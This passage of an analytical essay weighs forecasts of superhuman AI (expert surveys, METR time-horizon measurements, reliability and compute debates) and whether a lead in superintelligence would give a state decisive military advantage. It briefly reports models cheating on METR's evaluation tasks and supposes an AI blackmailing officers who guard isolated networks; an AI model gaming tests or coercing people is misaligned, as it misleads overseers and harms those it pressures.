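The dates for HLMI have also moved closer. The 50% date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, about 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18. Eight of those years had passed between the surveys, and the other 19 came from changes of opinion. If forecasters made full use of the available evidence, nobody could predict which way they would revise their dates. Repeated moves in one direction suggest that they react to new evidence too slowly.

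But this series is short, and most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. Before then, expectations had barely moved. A separate 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also produced a date of 2060 for human-level machine intelligence. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) summarises a 2026 review of the field, whose panel found that few people had predicted the current state of AI even five years earlier.

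AI Futures has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported in January 2026 that the group had just postponed its date for superintelligence to 2034. Less than a year later, the group thought 2027 was quite possible. In August, even its most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to the AI-driven acceleration that the group inferred from METR's report in November. Lifland and colleagues took this as a sign that their model was wrong. They deserve credit for saying so and changing their dates, but a government could hardly base a ten-year programme on forecasts that change by years within months.

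### Who gives the dates

Surveys have asked very different groups of people. One described in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) included AI researchers, robotics specialists and online readers of an article about a poker program. Forecasts can differ by background even among AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found that respondents from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 30 years and those from North America in 74. In 2023, respondents with a first degree from Asia still expected it 11 years earlier than the others.

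At least 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in its last two surveys did not respond. AI Impacts looked for signs that this had distorted the 2023 results and found no large effect. A bigger problem may be that the companies building the most advanced models now publish less at academic conferences, so their staff are probably under-represented. They know about models that outsiders haven't seen. Many also own shares in their companies, which are worth more if investors believe that superintelligence is near.

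The people who warn of superintelligence in 2027 have interests too. Many work for organisations that aim to prevent an AI catastrophe, and an early date brings them attention and perhaps donations. Mother Jones notes that they belong to a small community in which Christiano and Cotra, for example, are married to each other. METR, whose report changed many forecasts, needs Anthropic's permission to study the company. But people who forecast 2027 will be embarrassed within about a year if they are wrong, while those who forecast 2050 may never have to answer for their mistake.

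Foreign-policy specialists, who may influence governments more than AI researchers do, are no closer to agreement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, from July 2026, reports that they considered the capabilities of frontier AI in 2035 highly uncertain and disagreed about almost everything else.

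## What measured progress shows and why researchers disagree

Many predictions that superintelligence will arrive soon come from extending one trend, the growing length of the programming tasks that AI models can complete. People on both sides of the debate use METR's measurements of this trend. They mostly agree about how the models did in the tests, but not about what the results mean for other work.

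### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes, not how long the model takes. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the shortest take a person about a second. One of the longest is to write a program that matches payments across time zones and currencies. This took experts almost 24 hours on average, according to Marcus in *The latest AI scaling graph*.

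METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, and uses experts' estimates for some tasks without reliable times. The model then attempts each task six times, a program scores the attempts, and staff check for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve, which can be written as

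P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k).

P(t) is the chance of success at a task that takes people time t. H is the 50% horizon, the task length at which P(t) is one half, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, H is about 12 hours and k about 0.6. The curve therefore predicts success at about 82% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes. GPT-5 reached 214 minutes in August 2025. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of "at least 16 hours", but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks.

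The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or roughly tripled each year. After enlarging the task set in January 2026, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 89 days for the data since 2024, which is about a seventeenfold increase a year. Most later estimates are around four months, or eightfold a year.

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which gives results from a new set of much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months.

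### How firm the numbers are

The estimates are weakest for long tasks. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. When a model solves nearly everything, METR also has few failures to use in estimating an upper limit. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. He concludes that the acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

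METR also corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026, which lowered its estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12, according to the forum user tdko. The choice of tasks affects the estimates more. METR estimated 137 minutes for GPT-5 on the older set of tasks and 214 on the larger one.

The way cheating is scored can affect estimates even more. METR's June 2026 estimate of the time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which equals about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

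The human times are also uncertain. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, and that many of the tasks are unrealistic. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hired knew less about each task than someone who does similar work every day. If all the human times were ten times too long, the doubling time would stay the same, but each horizon would be a tenth of its published value. At four months per doubling, that would delay every milestone by about 13 months.

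### The Epoch index and the short life of hard tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more kinds of work. Epoch AI estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models that never took the same tests. GPT-4 scored about 126 and GPT-6 Astra 167. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article, reports that Epoch estimates progress at 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's own version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

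Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five points on the index have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's recent figures. This only weakly confirms those figures, because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR had already measured.

Individual tests become useless much faster. When Epoch launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. Fourteen months later, Astra solved nearly all of a corrected set. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score was about 0.5% in March 2026, and Astra scored 62.7% six months later. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from about 5% to 25% during 2025.

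Costs have fallen too. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026) calculates that the price of a correct answer on a test of graduate-level science questions has dropped from 30 cents to 0.04 cents. About 180 models are now better than GPT-4 was at its release, and 19 of them run on a smartphone.

AI models can score well on a test without being useful in practice. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, language models had beaten people at a reading-comprehension test by 2018 but were useless for most tasks.

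### From 16 hours to a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times 16 hours, so a 16-hour horizon would reach a working year after about seven more doublings (2⁷ = 128). The table shows how much the date depends on the starting point and the pace of doubling.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, 50% success, March 2026 | 7 | 28 months (July 2028) | 49 months (April 2030) |
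| 40 hours, presumably 50% success, September 2026 | 5.6 | 23 months (August 2028) | 40 months (January 2030) |
| 4 hours, 80% success, March 2026 | 9 | 36 months (March 2029) | 63 months (June 2031) |

The first and third rows are for Claude Mythos Preview, and the second is for GPT-6 Astra. All three assume that the pace stays constant for years, which past data can't guarantee.

Even if the dates were right, a model with a year-long horizon might not outperform the best people at most work. METR gives several reasons. Its task times are for people new to the project, such as freelancers, who may need a week for what an established employee does in a day. Its tasks are mainly in computing, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. Most jobs also involve other people and have no automatic test of success.

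METR times ordinary professionals, which also makes it hard to compare models with the best people. A year-long horizon would mean that a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take such a person a year. Some work, such as finding a new physical theory, is beyond most professionals however long they have. A time horizon can't measure success at a task that nobody has completed, because there is no human time for it.

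A model might also surpass everyone in one field without the measure showing it. In his newsletter *AI #196*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. The claim needs independent confirmation. If it holds, a machine has helped solve a problem that the best mathematicians had failed to solve.

### Whether language models can get there

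Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that by the age of four, a child has taken in roughly as much data through the eyes as a very large training set contains in text. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the eyes send the brain 2 million bytes a second, this adds up to about 10¹⁴ bytes. The child learns from seeing how objects move and what happens when someone pushes them, which text describes poorly. LeCun wants machines to learn a model of the world from video and other sensory data, and to use it for planning.

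He has also argued that a language model's errors accumulate, because each token has a small chance of making the answer wrong. This argument has held up less well, since the horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours in three years, about 270-fold. The models must have become far less error-prone or much better at correcting themselves, and probably both.

Bengio and his co-authors draw the opposite conclusion from recent progress. They note that the gains of 2025 came largely from better training methods, without larger training runs, and infer that AI is more likely to keep improving than to plateau. On OpenAI's launch page for Astra, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calls the model a "meaningful step change", partly because it learns to solve unfamiliar environments more efficiently. This partly answers LeCun's complaint, but those environments are small computer games that include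 little of the physical world.

A fair test would give a model and a person the same unfamiliar job, such as running a chemistry laboratory, and compare how much experience each needs to do it well. If language models much more capable than today's still needed thousands of times as much experience as people, LeCun would probably be right. The two sides would first have to agree on what counts as a language model, because current systems already combine a language model with tools, outside memory and reinforcement learning.

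### What 50% success is worth

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph based on 50% success doesn't measure reliability at all. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, compared with 12 hours at 50%. Extending the same curve gives about 5 minutes at 95% success and 20 seconds at 99%. METR doesn't publish these last two figures, and a fitted curve is least trustworthy at its ends, but they illustrate Marcus's concern that an engineer who needs 99% reliability would have to check nearly all of the system's work.

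METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher reliability to follow the same trend. If so, requiring more reliability would delay useful automation but not prevent it. On the curve for Opus 4.6, the 95% horizon is about seven doublings behind the 50% horizon, a delay of a little over two years if each doubling takes four months.

A model that succeeds half the time may already be very useful where people can easily check its results. Retrying doesn't always help, though, because attempts at the same task aren't independent. If they were, and each had a 50% chance of success, seven attempts would produce at least one success more than 99% of the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest,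 so retrying would help only with that last group.

To resolve this, METR would have to measure the 95% or 99% horizon directly for several generations of models. METR says these measurements would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### How long spending can keep growing

Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+" because companies can't keep increasing their use of computing power so quickly. For example, when reinforcement learning takes 1% of a model's training budget, a company can use ten times as much of it and raise the total cost by only 9%. Once it takes half of the budget, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. For this reason, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that time horizons will return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, although its author's median estimate is still three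 years until AGI.

Epoch AI is more optimistic about physical limits. It estimated in 2024 that there would be enough electricity, chips and data by 2030 for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, some 10,000 times as many as for GPT-4, though investors would still have to pay for it.

Researchers disagree about what has driven recent progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused Anthropic's recent acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to AI's help with research. The estimate of a twofold speed-up was uncertain, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no major obstacle in computing power, data or algorithms over the next 12 months, but wasn't confident about this. Naam, by contrast, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending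 and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

METR's finding also leaves much of Ord's argument standing. Even if computing power grew no faster than before while progress sped up, progress may still depend on that growth continuing. The best evidence would come if growth in computing power clearly slowed and companies published how much they used for each model. Ord's explanation would be doubtful if horizons still doubled every four months, but he would have been right if their growth slowed too.

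### Tidy tasks and messy work

Researchers also disagree about how well skills learned on tasks that a program can check carry over to work that can't be checked this way. METR's newest tests include some of this work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed these more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

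Even checkable work can be hard if it needs new ideas. In a METR experiment described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model after volunteers had already made that training very fast. People need about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% improvement. With up to $10,000 per attempt, the two best models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, achieved improvements of about 1.5% and 1%.

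The most useful data come from ordinary work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

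Naam uses such data to argue that the famous charts are badly misleading. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tests and the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times as long. If the gap stayed at 33 times, it would delay events by only five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. But Naam also makes the stronger claim that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened much more slowly than the charts predict.

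OpenAI's published percentages suggest a different pace at 50% success. A curve like METR's, fitted to the two task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling roughly every five months. This is a rough estimate from four percentages, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the kinds of tasks they gave the agents. But the estimate is compatible with Naam's finding. Agents may be improving quickly on harder research tasks while still failing at many easy ones, which would raise the 50% horizon much faster than the 80% one.

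The trend also appears to extend beyond programming. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other tasks, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but very different absolute horizons. However, most of these tests had clear criteria for success, so they provide less evidence about judgement.

METR could help answer this question by repeating its judgement tasks with each new generation of models. If its staff began to prefer AI-designed evaluations to their own in blind comparisons, that would be strong evidence that skills carry over. The sceptics' case would strengthen if models kept failing at such work while their horizons on checkable tasks grew from weeks to months.

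### From ability to effect

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and his fellow computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argue that even very capable AI will change the world over decades, because companies first have to turn new methods into products, then customers have to adopt the products, and then organisations have to change how they work. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing one large steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, when they rearranged factories around many small motors.

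Leopold Aschenbrenner expected later AI systems to avoid much of this delay. He thought they would work like remote employees, who can join a company, read its documents and use its software without anyone redesigning the firm. A capable enough agent could also help to reorganise the work around itself, which an electric motor could not do in a factory.

AI companies' staff are adopting agents quickly. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62% in a month. But these researchers are probably much readier to adopt agents than other workers, since they understand the technology and their employer owns it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain errors, and that the extra activity doesn't prove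 that science is moving faster.

The disagreement is easier to test now that models have time horizons of a week or more. If productivity outside the software industry still grew at its usual rate in 2030, after several years of such models, Narayanan and Kapoor's account would have passed a difficult test. Their account would be much harder to defend if new firms with a handful of people and thousands of agents took large markets from established companies within a year or two.

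## Whether the first state to get there would gain a decisive military advantage

Premise 3 of the military argument is that the first state to build a superintelligence would gain decisive military power. Premise 4 is that a state can build one first and keep its lead if it tries. The two premises depend on each other because the state has to stay ahead long enough to turn its lead into weapons.

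Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages that would let its holder achieve complete world domination. Most military leads fall far short of this. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea and a vastly larger economy, but has not been able to make North Korea give up its weapons. Winter-Levy and Lalwani, two security analysts, point out that the United States is also 15 times as wealthy as Russia and still can't impose its will on Russia, which can credibly threaten nuclear retaliation.

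Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* proposes a more concrete test. A state has a decisive strategic advantage if it can disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at the same time without suffering unacceptable damage in return. A state that fails this test may still have an enormous lead. Because only nine states have nuclear weapons, superhuman weapons research could leave most of the world defenceless against the leading state without giving that state power over China, Russia or the United States.

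### The Gulf War comparison

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner illustrates premise 3 with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition had roughly equal numbers at best. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in areas such as guided weapons, sensors and early stealth aircraft.

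Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists would do decades of military research in that time. If an intelligence explosion is fast, he thinks even a few months could plausibly be enough.

The comparison has weaknesses. The coalition had spent years building its weapons and training with them, and its F-117 stealth aircraft had first flown a decade before the war. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that better technology produced such a one-sided result only because the Iraqis also made serious mistakes, which a more skilled army would have avoided. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition could attack without risking the loss of a city. Aschenbrenner recognises this last difference, and his case for a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival depends on his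 claim that superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy the rival's nuclear forces before they could be used.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called a similar prospect a "strategic monopoly". *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, summarises their view that the prospect of one state's dominance would pose an unacceptable threat to the others. On this view, rivals would try to sabotage the leader's project before it succeeded, so even a real monopoly might be hard to reach.

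### What a lead of a few months is worth

The military value of a lead depends on how long it lasts and how much faster research runs for the leading state. If research runs ten times faster, a state with a six-month lead can do five years of ordinary research in that time. Its rival does six months of research over the same period, which reduces the gap to four and a half years. The table shows the gap for shorter leads and smaller speed-ups.

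| Lead | Speed of research | Ordinary research done during the lead | Gap over the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 times | 5 years | 4.5 years |
| 2 months | 10 times | 20 months | 18 months |
| 6 months | 3 times | 18 months | 12 months |
| 2 months | 3 times | 6 months | 4 months |

None of these gaps comes close to the 20- to 30-year gap in the Gulf War. A state whose research ran at ten times the usual speed would need a lead of about 2.2 years to open a 20-year gap. With a lead of six months, its research would have to run at about 41 times the usual speed.

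The table also leaves out the time needed to test, build and field anything. Suppose this takes three years in both states. The leader finishes its new designs at the end of its six-month lead and fields the weapons in month 42. The rival gets the same AI in month 6, has equivalent designs by month 12 and fields them in month 48. The leader alone has these weapons for six months, the same as its original lead. Faster research makes the weapons better but doesn't lengthen this period. Later generations of the leader's weapons would also be ahead as long as both states maintained their pace.

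The rival would also have had three years' warning that something was coming. It could use that time to hide its forces, build decoys or study the leader's factories from space. A superintelligence might shorten that warning, for example by replacing some tests with simulations. The lead is therefore most dangerous when a new weapon needs hardly any testing or production.

### Cyber attack

A cyber weapon is a program, so a state could use it soon after writing it. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences might be able to shut down a less advanced military by hacking alone, before their owner had deployed them widely.

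Today's systems provide limited evidence about this. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a company network in some of its attempts. Nobody was defending the network, and a nuclear command system is presumably a much harder target.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that hacking could disarm a nuclear power. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he notes that states already keep much of their nuclear equipment air-gapped, or disconnected from outside networks, and could do so more rigorously. They could protect the remaining radio links by combining strong encryption with random code tables printed on paper. The effects of an attack on communications would also be temporary,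 so to remove the threat for good, the attacker would have to follow it with bombing or overthrow the government before the links came back.

Fearon expects cyber attacks to make commanders less sure of their own forces. If a radar fails on the first day of a war, its operators may not know whether they have a faulty part or an intruder. If both sides have this worry, it could slightly discourage them from starting wars. But he concedes that if only one state had AI that could find every intruder in its own systems while disabling the enemy's communications and sensors, its conventional forces might become much stronger, at least for a while. He doesn't know whether this is realistic.

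A defending state whose best model was four months behind might still use it to help programmers find and fix many software flaws before an attacker exploited them. It would also have to install the fixes, which armed forces with old equipment often do slowly.

### Submarines, mobile missiles and missile defence

Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to hit back after absorbing a nuclear attack. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Winter-Levy and Lalwani described three ways to undermine it. An attacker could destroy all of the rival's weapons in a first strike, cut the communications that carry the order to launch, or intercept the missiles in flight. The two also said that whether deterrence survives will shape both the risks and the stakes of the AI competition.

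In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) makes the most detailed argument that deterrence might fail. The attacker would need to do several very expensive things at once, which Pimpale expects AI to make affordable by the mid-2030s. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and satellites with suitable lasers could detect even a stationary one at depths of up to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. The same radar satellites would look for truck-mounted missile launchers, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down any missiles that survived the attack.

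Pruet and colleagues give an example of how such progress could overtake military planning. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, the field would go through a century of ordinary progress by 2040. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class nuclear submarines. Before the last one's first patrol, sensing technology would be fifty years beyond what the submarine's designers would have expected at the end of its service life.

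Fearon replies that an attacker would need thousands of uncertain steps to work on the same day, and could never rehearse the whole operation. Suppose, for example, that a rival has 400 nuclear missiles on separate launchers. The attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, and its defences have a 90% chance of stopping each missile that survives. If all these events are independent, the chance that at least one missile gets through is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about one in three. Raising the two probabilities to 99.9% and 99% reduces the chance to 0.4%. A single missile could destroy a city, and without a realistic test the attacker can't tell which probabilities are right.

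The rival could also make the task harder. According to Fearon, it could build large numbers of decoys, or use hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably. The United States, Russia and China could each move missile submarines into a large inland lake, where foreign navies can't follow. A desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities in advance, as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences can't stop, partly in response to American missile defence.

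Pimpale accepts that a rival could respond but thinks it might not be able to afford to. He compares the two sides' costs. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, missile defence is a losing proposition. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage.

Pimpale's example requires interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper, but he forecasts only a tenfold fall in costs. A tenfold fall would make an interceptor as expensive as the missile, and decoys would cost the rival much less than either. Even a tenfold fall looks ambitious on the evidence he gives. Research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending at two American rocket companies. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest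 of the reduction would have to come from production, where Pimpale identifies some overpriced parts. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

Supporters of premise 3 can always suggest a further power that would defeat a countermeasure. Fearon compares this to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* in which the players make up the rules as they go. For example, supporters can say that the AI might blackmail the officers who run isolated networks if it can't hack them, or that it might detect every smuggler if smuggled bombs can get past missile defence. Fearon can't prove that such powers are impossible, but he argues that they would be a bad reason to race, because nobody could trust even their own government with them.

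On present evidence, Fearon's argument is stronger. An attacker has to find nearly all of the defender's weapons, because a few surviving ones are enough for the defender, and constellations of thousands of satellites would be hard to build in secret. His conclusion is weaker for a state with a small arsenal and few places to hide it. It would also be weaker if a superintelligence came up with a cheap method that nobody has considered, because rivals would not have prepared for it.

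### Drones and robot armies

Aschenbrenner expects robots to build factories that build more robots, until the leading state can overwhelm its rivals with billions of drones. Millions of mouse-sized drones might also cross a border undetected to find and sabotage nuclear weapons.

Such forces could easily decide a war against a state without nuclear weapons. Fearon notes that drones have already helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine hold back Russian forces. He expects AI to favour defenders somewhat, because attackers have to cross open ground and better sensors make that more dangerous. A state that invaded a nuclear power with an unbeatable drone army could still lose its own cities to nuclear retaliation.

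The leading state could still gain something from a nuclear-armed rival in a dispute over less vital territory. The outcome of such a crisis depends partly on which side cares more, and a rival might not risk nuclear war for a distant island. Fearon's example is Taiwan, where better targeting could help China disable American bases and ships in the western Pacific at the start of an attack. This would be a large military change, and a decisive one for the people of Taiwan, but it would not let China dictate to the United States.

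### Better plans

A state with an AI that was better at strategy than any general might win with ordinary weapons. Pruet and colleagues list this possibility among the main uncertainties about AI and deterrence. They report that AI can already forecast world events about as accurately as experts.

Fearon argues that some things would remain unpredictable to any machine. If a general chooses between two routes by tossing a coin in private, no enemy AI can know which route the army will take before the order goes out. Wars also depend on so many small interactions that nobody can collect the information needed to predict them. And since every war is different, a government would have trouble telling whether its AI's forecasts were better than its generals' or only more confident.

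Good strategy doesn't require exact prediction. Poker programs beat professionals without knowing which cards will come next, because they make slightly better bets over many hands. An AI military planner with the same skill could win more often across a long campaign of small decisions about fuel, repairs and where to send reserves. Its advantage would be smaller in a nuclear first strike, which depends on a single decision.

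### Factories, procurement and organisations

Even a brilliant design has no military effect until somebody builds it and soldiers learn to use it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that how widely a country adopts general-purpose technologies matters most. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in the new chemical industry, but the United States rose furthest because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts throughout its economy. If AI follows this pattern, the first state to reach superintelligence could still fall behind one that used slightly older systems in every factory.

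Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how far an organisation must change to use it. Britain was the first to build a true aircraft carrier, but the United States and Japan got more out of carriers in the Second World War because they had reorganised their fleets around them. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the impact of AI on the military depends mainly on how well the military assimilates it, and that a military that can't do this won't benefit from AI, however much is available.

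But a superintelligence could help with these problems too. It could design factories as well as drones, write training manuals and run supply chains. Robots with preloaded skills need no training. A state might even set up a new force alongside the old one, so that admirals would not have to agree to give up ships.

How much this would help depends on which delays remain. A ten-year weapons programme might spend four years on design and six on testing, production and training. If AI makes only the design work ten times faster, the programme still takes 6.4 years. If it also halves the rest, the total is 3.4 years. To finish in one year, it would have to make the rest ten times faster too, and some of that time goes on pouring concrete, test-firing missiles and winning votes in a legislature. Fearon adds that people in large organisations want different things and often hide what they know,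 which better designs can't change. A dictator could overrule some of them, but dictators tend to get poor information.

Jacob Stokes's CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI* looks at power more broadly. According to an Italian article about it, *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (Il Quotidiano del Sud, 2026), the report identifies five ways AGI could change the balance between the United States and China. AGI could speed up economic growth and production, increase a state's influence over the information people around the world receive, and provide new military capabilities. Its makers could also lose control of it, and it could have wider political consequences. A state could therefore gain in one way and lose in another. For example, it might have the best missiles in the world while mass unemployment turned voters against its government.

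### How long a lead would last

Premise 4 requires the winner to stay ahead while all this happens. Current leads in AI are short. Epoch AI has estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about four months behind the best models in overall capability. AISI estimates that the gap in cyber skills is four to seven months. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article, puts China two to three months behind the United States, although many people once assumed the American lead was more than a year.

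These estimates compare models that outsiders can test. A company may have a much better model in private, so the true gap could be longer. The gap could also widen quickly for a time if AI progress became self-accelerating. An article in The Cipher Brief describes AI as a continuous technology in which no single threshold gives anyone a lasting advantage, and by that reasoning a wider gap would probably not matter.

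A rival can also narrow the gap by stealing a model. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. A spy with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in under half an hour. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that China could steal a finished automated AI researcher and start its own intelligence explosion. If China also took fewer precautions, it might overtake the state that had trained the model. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

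Regular theft would limit the lead. If spies obtained the newest model every three months, the leader could never be much more than three months ahead in software. The thief would still need chips to run the stolen model. With a tenth of the leader's chips, it could run a tenth as many copies at the same speed, so it would do research more slowly. Aschenbrenner thought China might close the gap in chips too, because its chips were only two or three times worse for the price and it had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

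A rival that can't steal a model can try to copy it from its outputs, a method known as distillation. The rival sends the model millions of questions, often through ordinary customer accounts, and trains its own model to give the same answers. This costs far less than discovering how to produce such answers independently. The copy is usually weaker, and the method works only on a model that the rival can query. A government could keep its best system secret, but the company that built it would then lose customer revenue that helps buy more chips.

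Revenue from AI could make a lead last longer. A report from RAND, an American research organisation, examines when economic feedback turns a temporary technological lead into a lasting limit on a rival's ability to compete. A leader might use its AI to earn more, spend the profits on chips and pull further ahead. The same process could instead help a follower that sold cheaper models to more people.

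The leading state might not know that it was ahead. Stokes notes that AI is in many ways harder for intelligence agencies to monitor than a nuclear programme, because the chips, data centres and electricity it needs have ordinary civilian uses. A government could believe it had a year's lead when it had only a month's. To gain a decisive advantage from a lead of unknown length, it would have to threaten or attack a nuclear-armed rival quickly, using weapons that nobody had tried in a war.

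## How the expectation is used in United States strategy

Officials in Washington have described AI as a race in most of their main policy documents since 2024. Only two of these, a recommendation to Congress and a section of a defence law, deal directly with AI at or beyond the human level. The others would make sense even if AI never became more than a very useful tool, although they are often written as if much more were at stake.

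### From the 2024 memorandum to the Pentagon's AI strategy

President Joe Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 is mainly about ordinary AI. He told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt it with "responsible speed", because the government otherwise risked "losing ground to strategic competitors". He also asked them to consider how language models and other general-purpose systems could transform their work, and told the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of frontier models before their release. He did not ask anyone to build a superintelligence. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said at the time that experts disagreed about how fast AI would improve, so the government had to prepare for the whole range.

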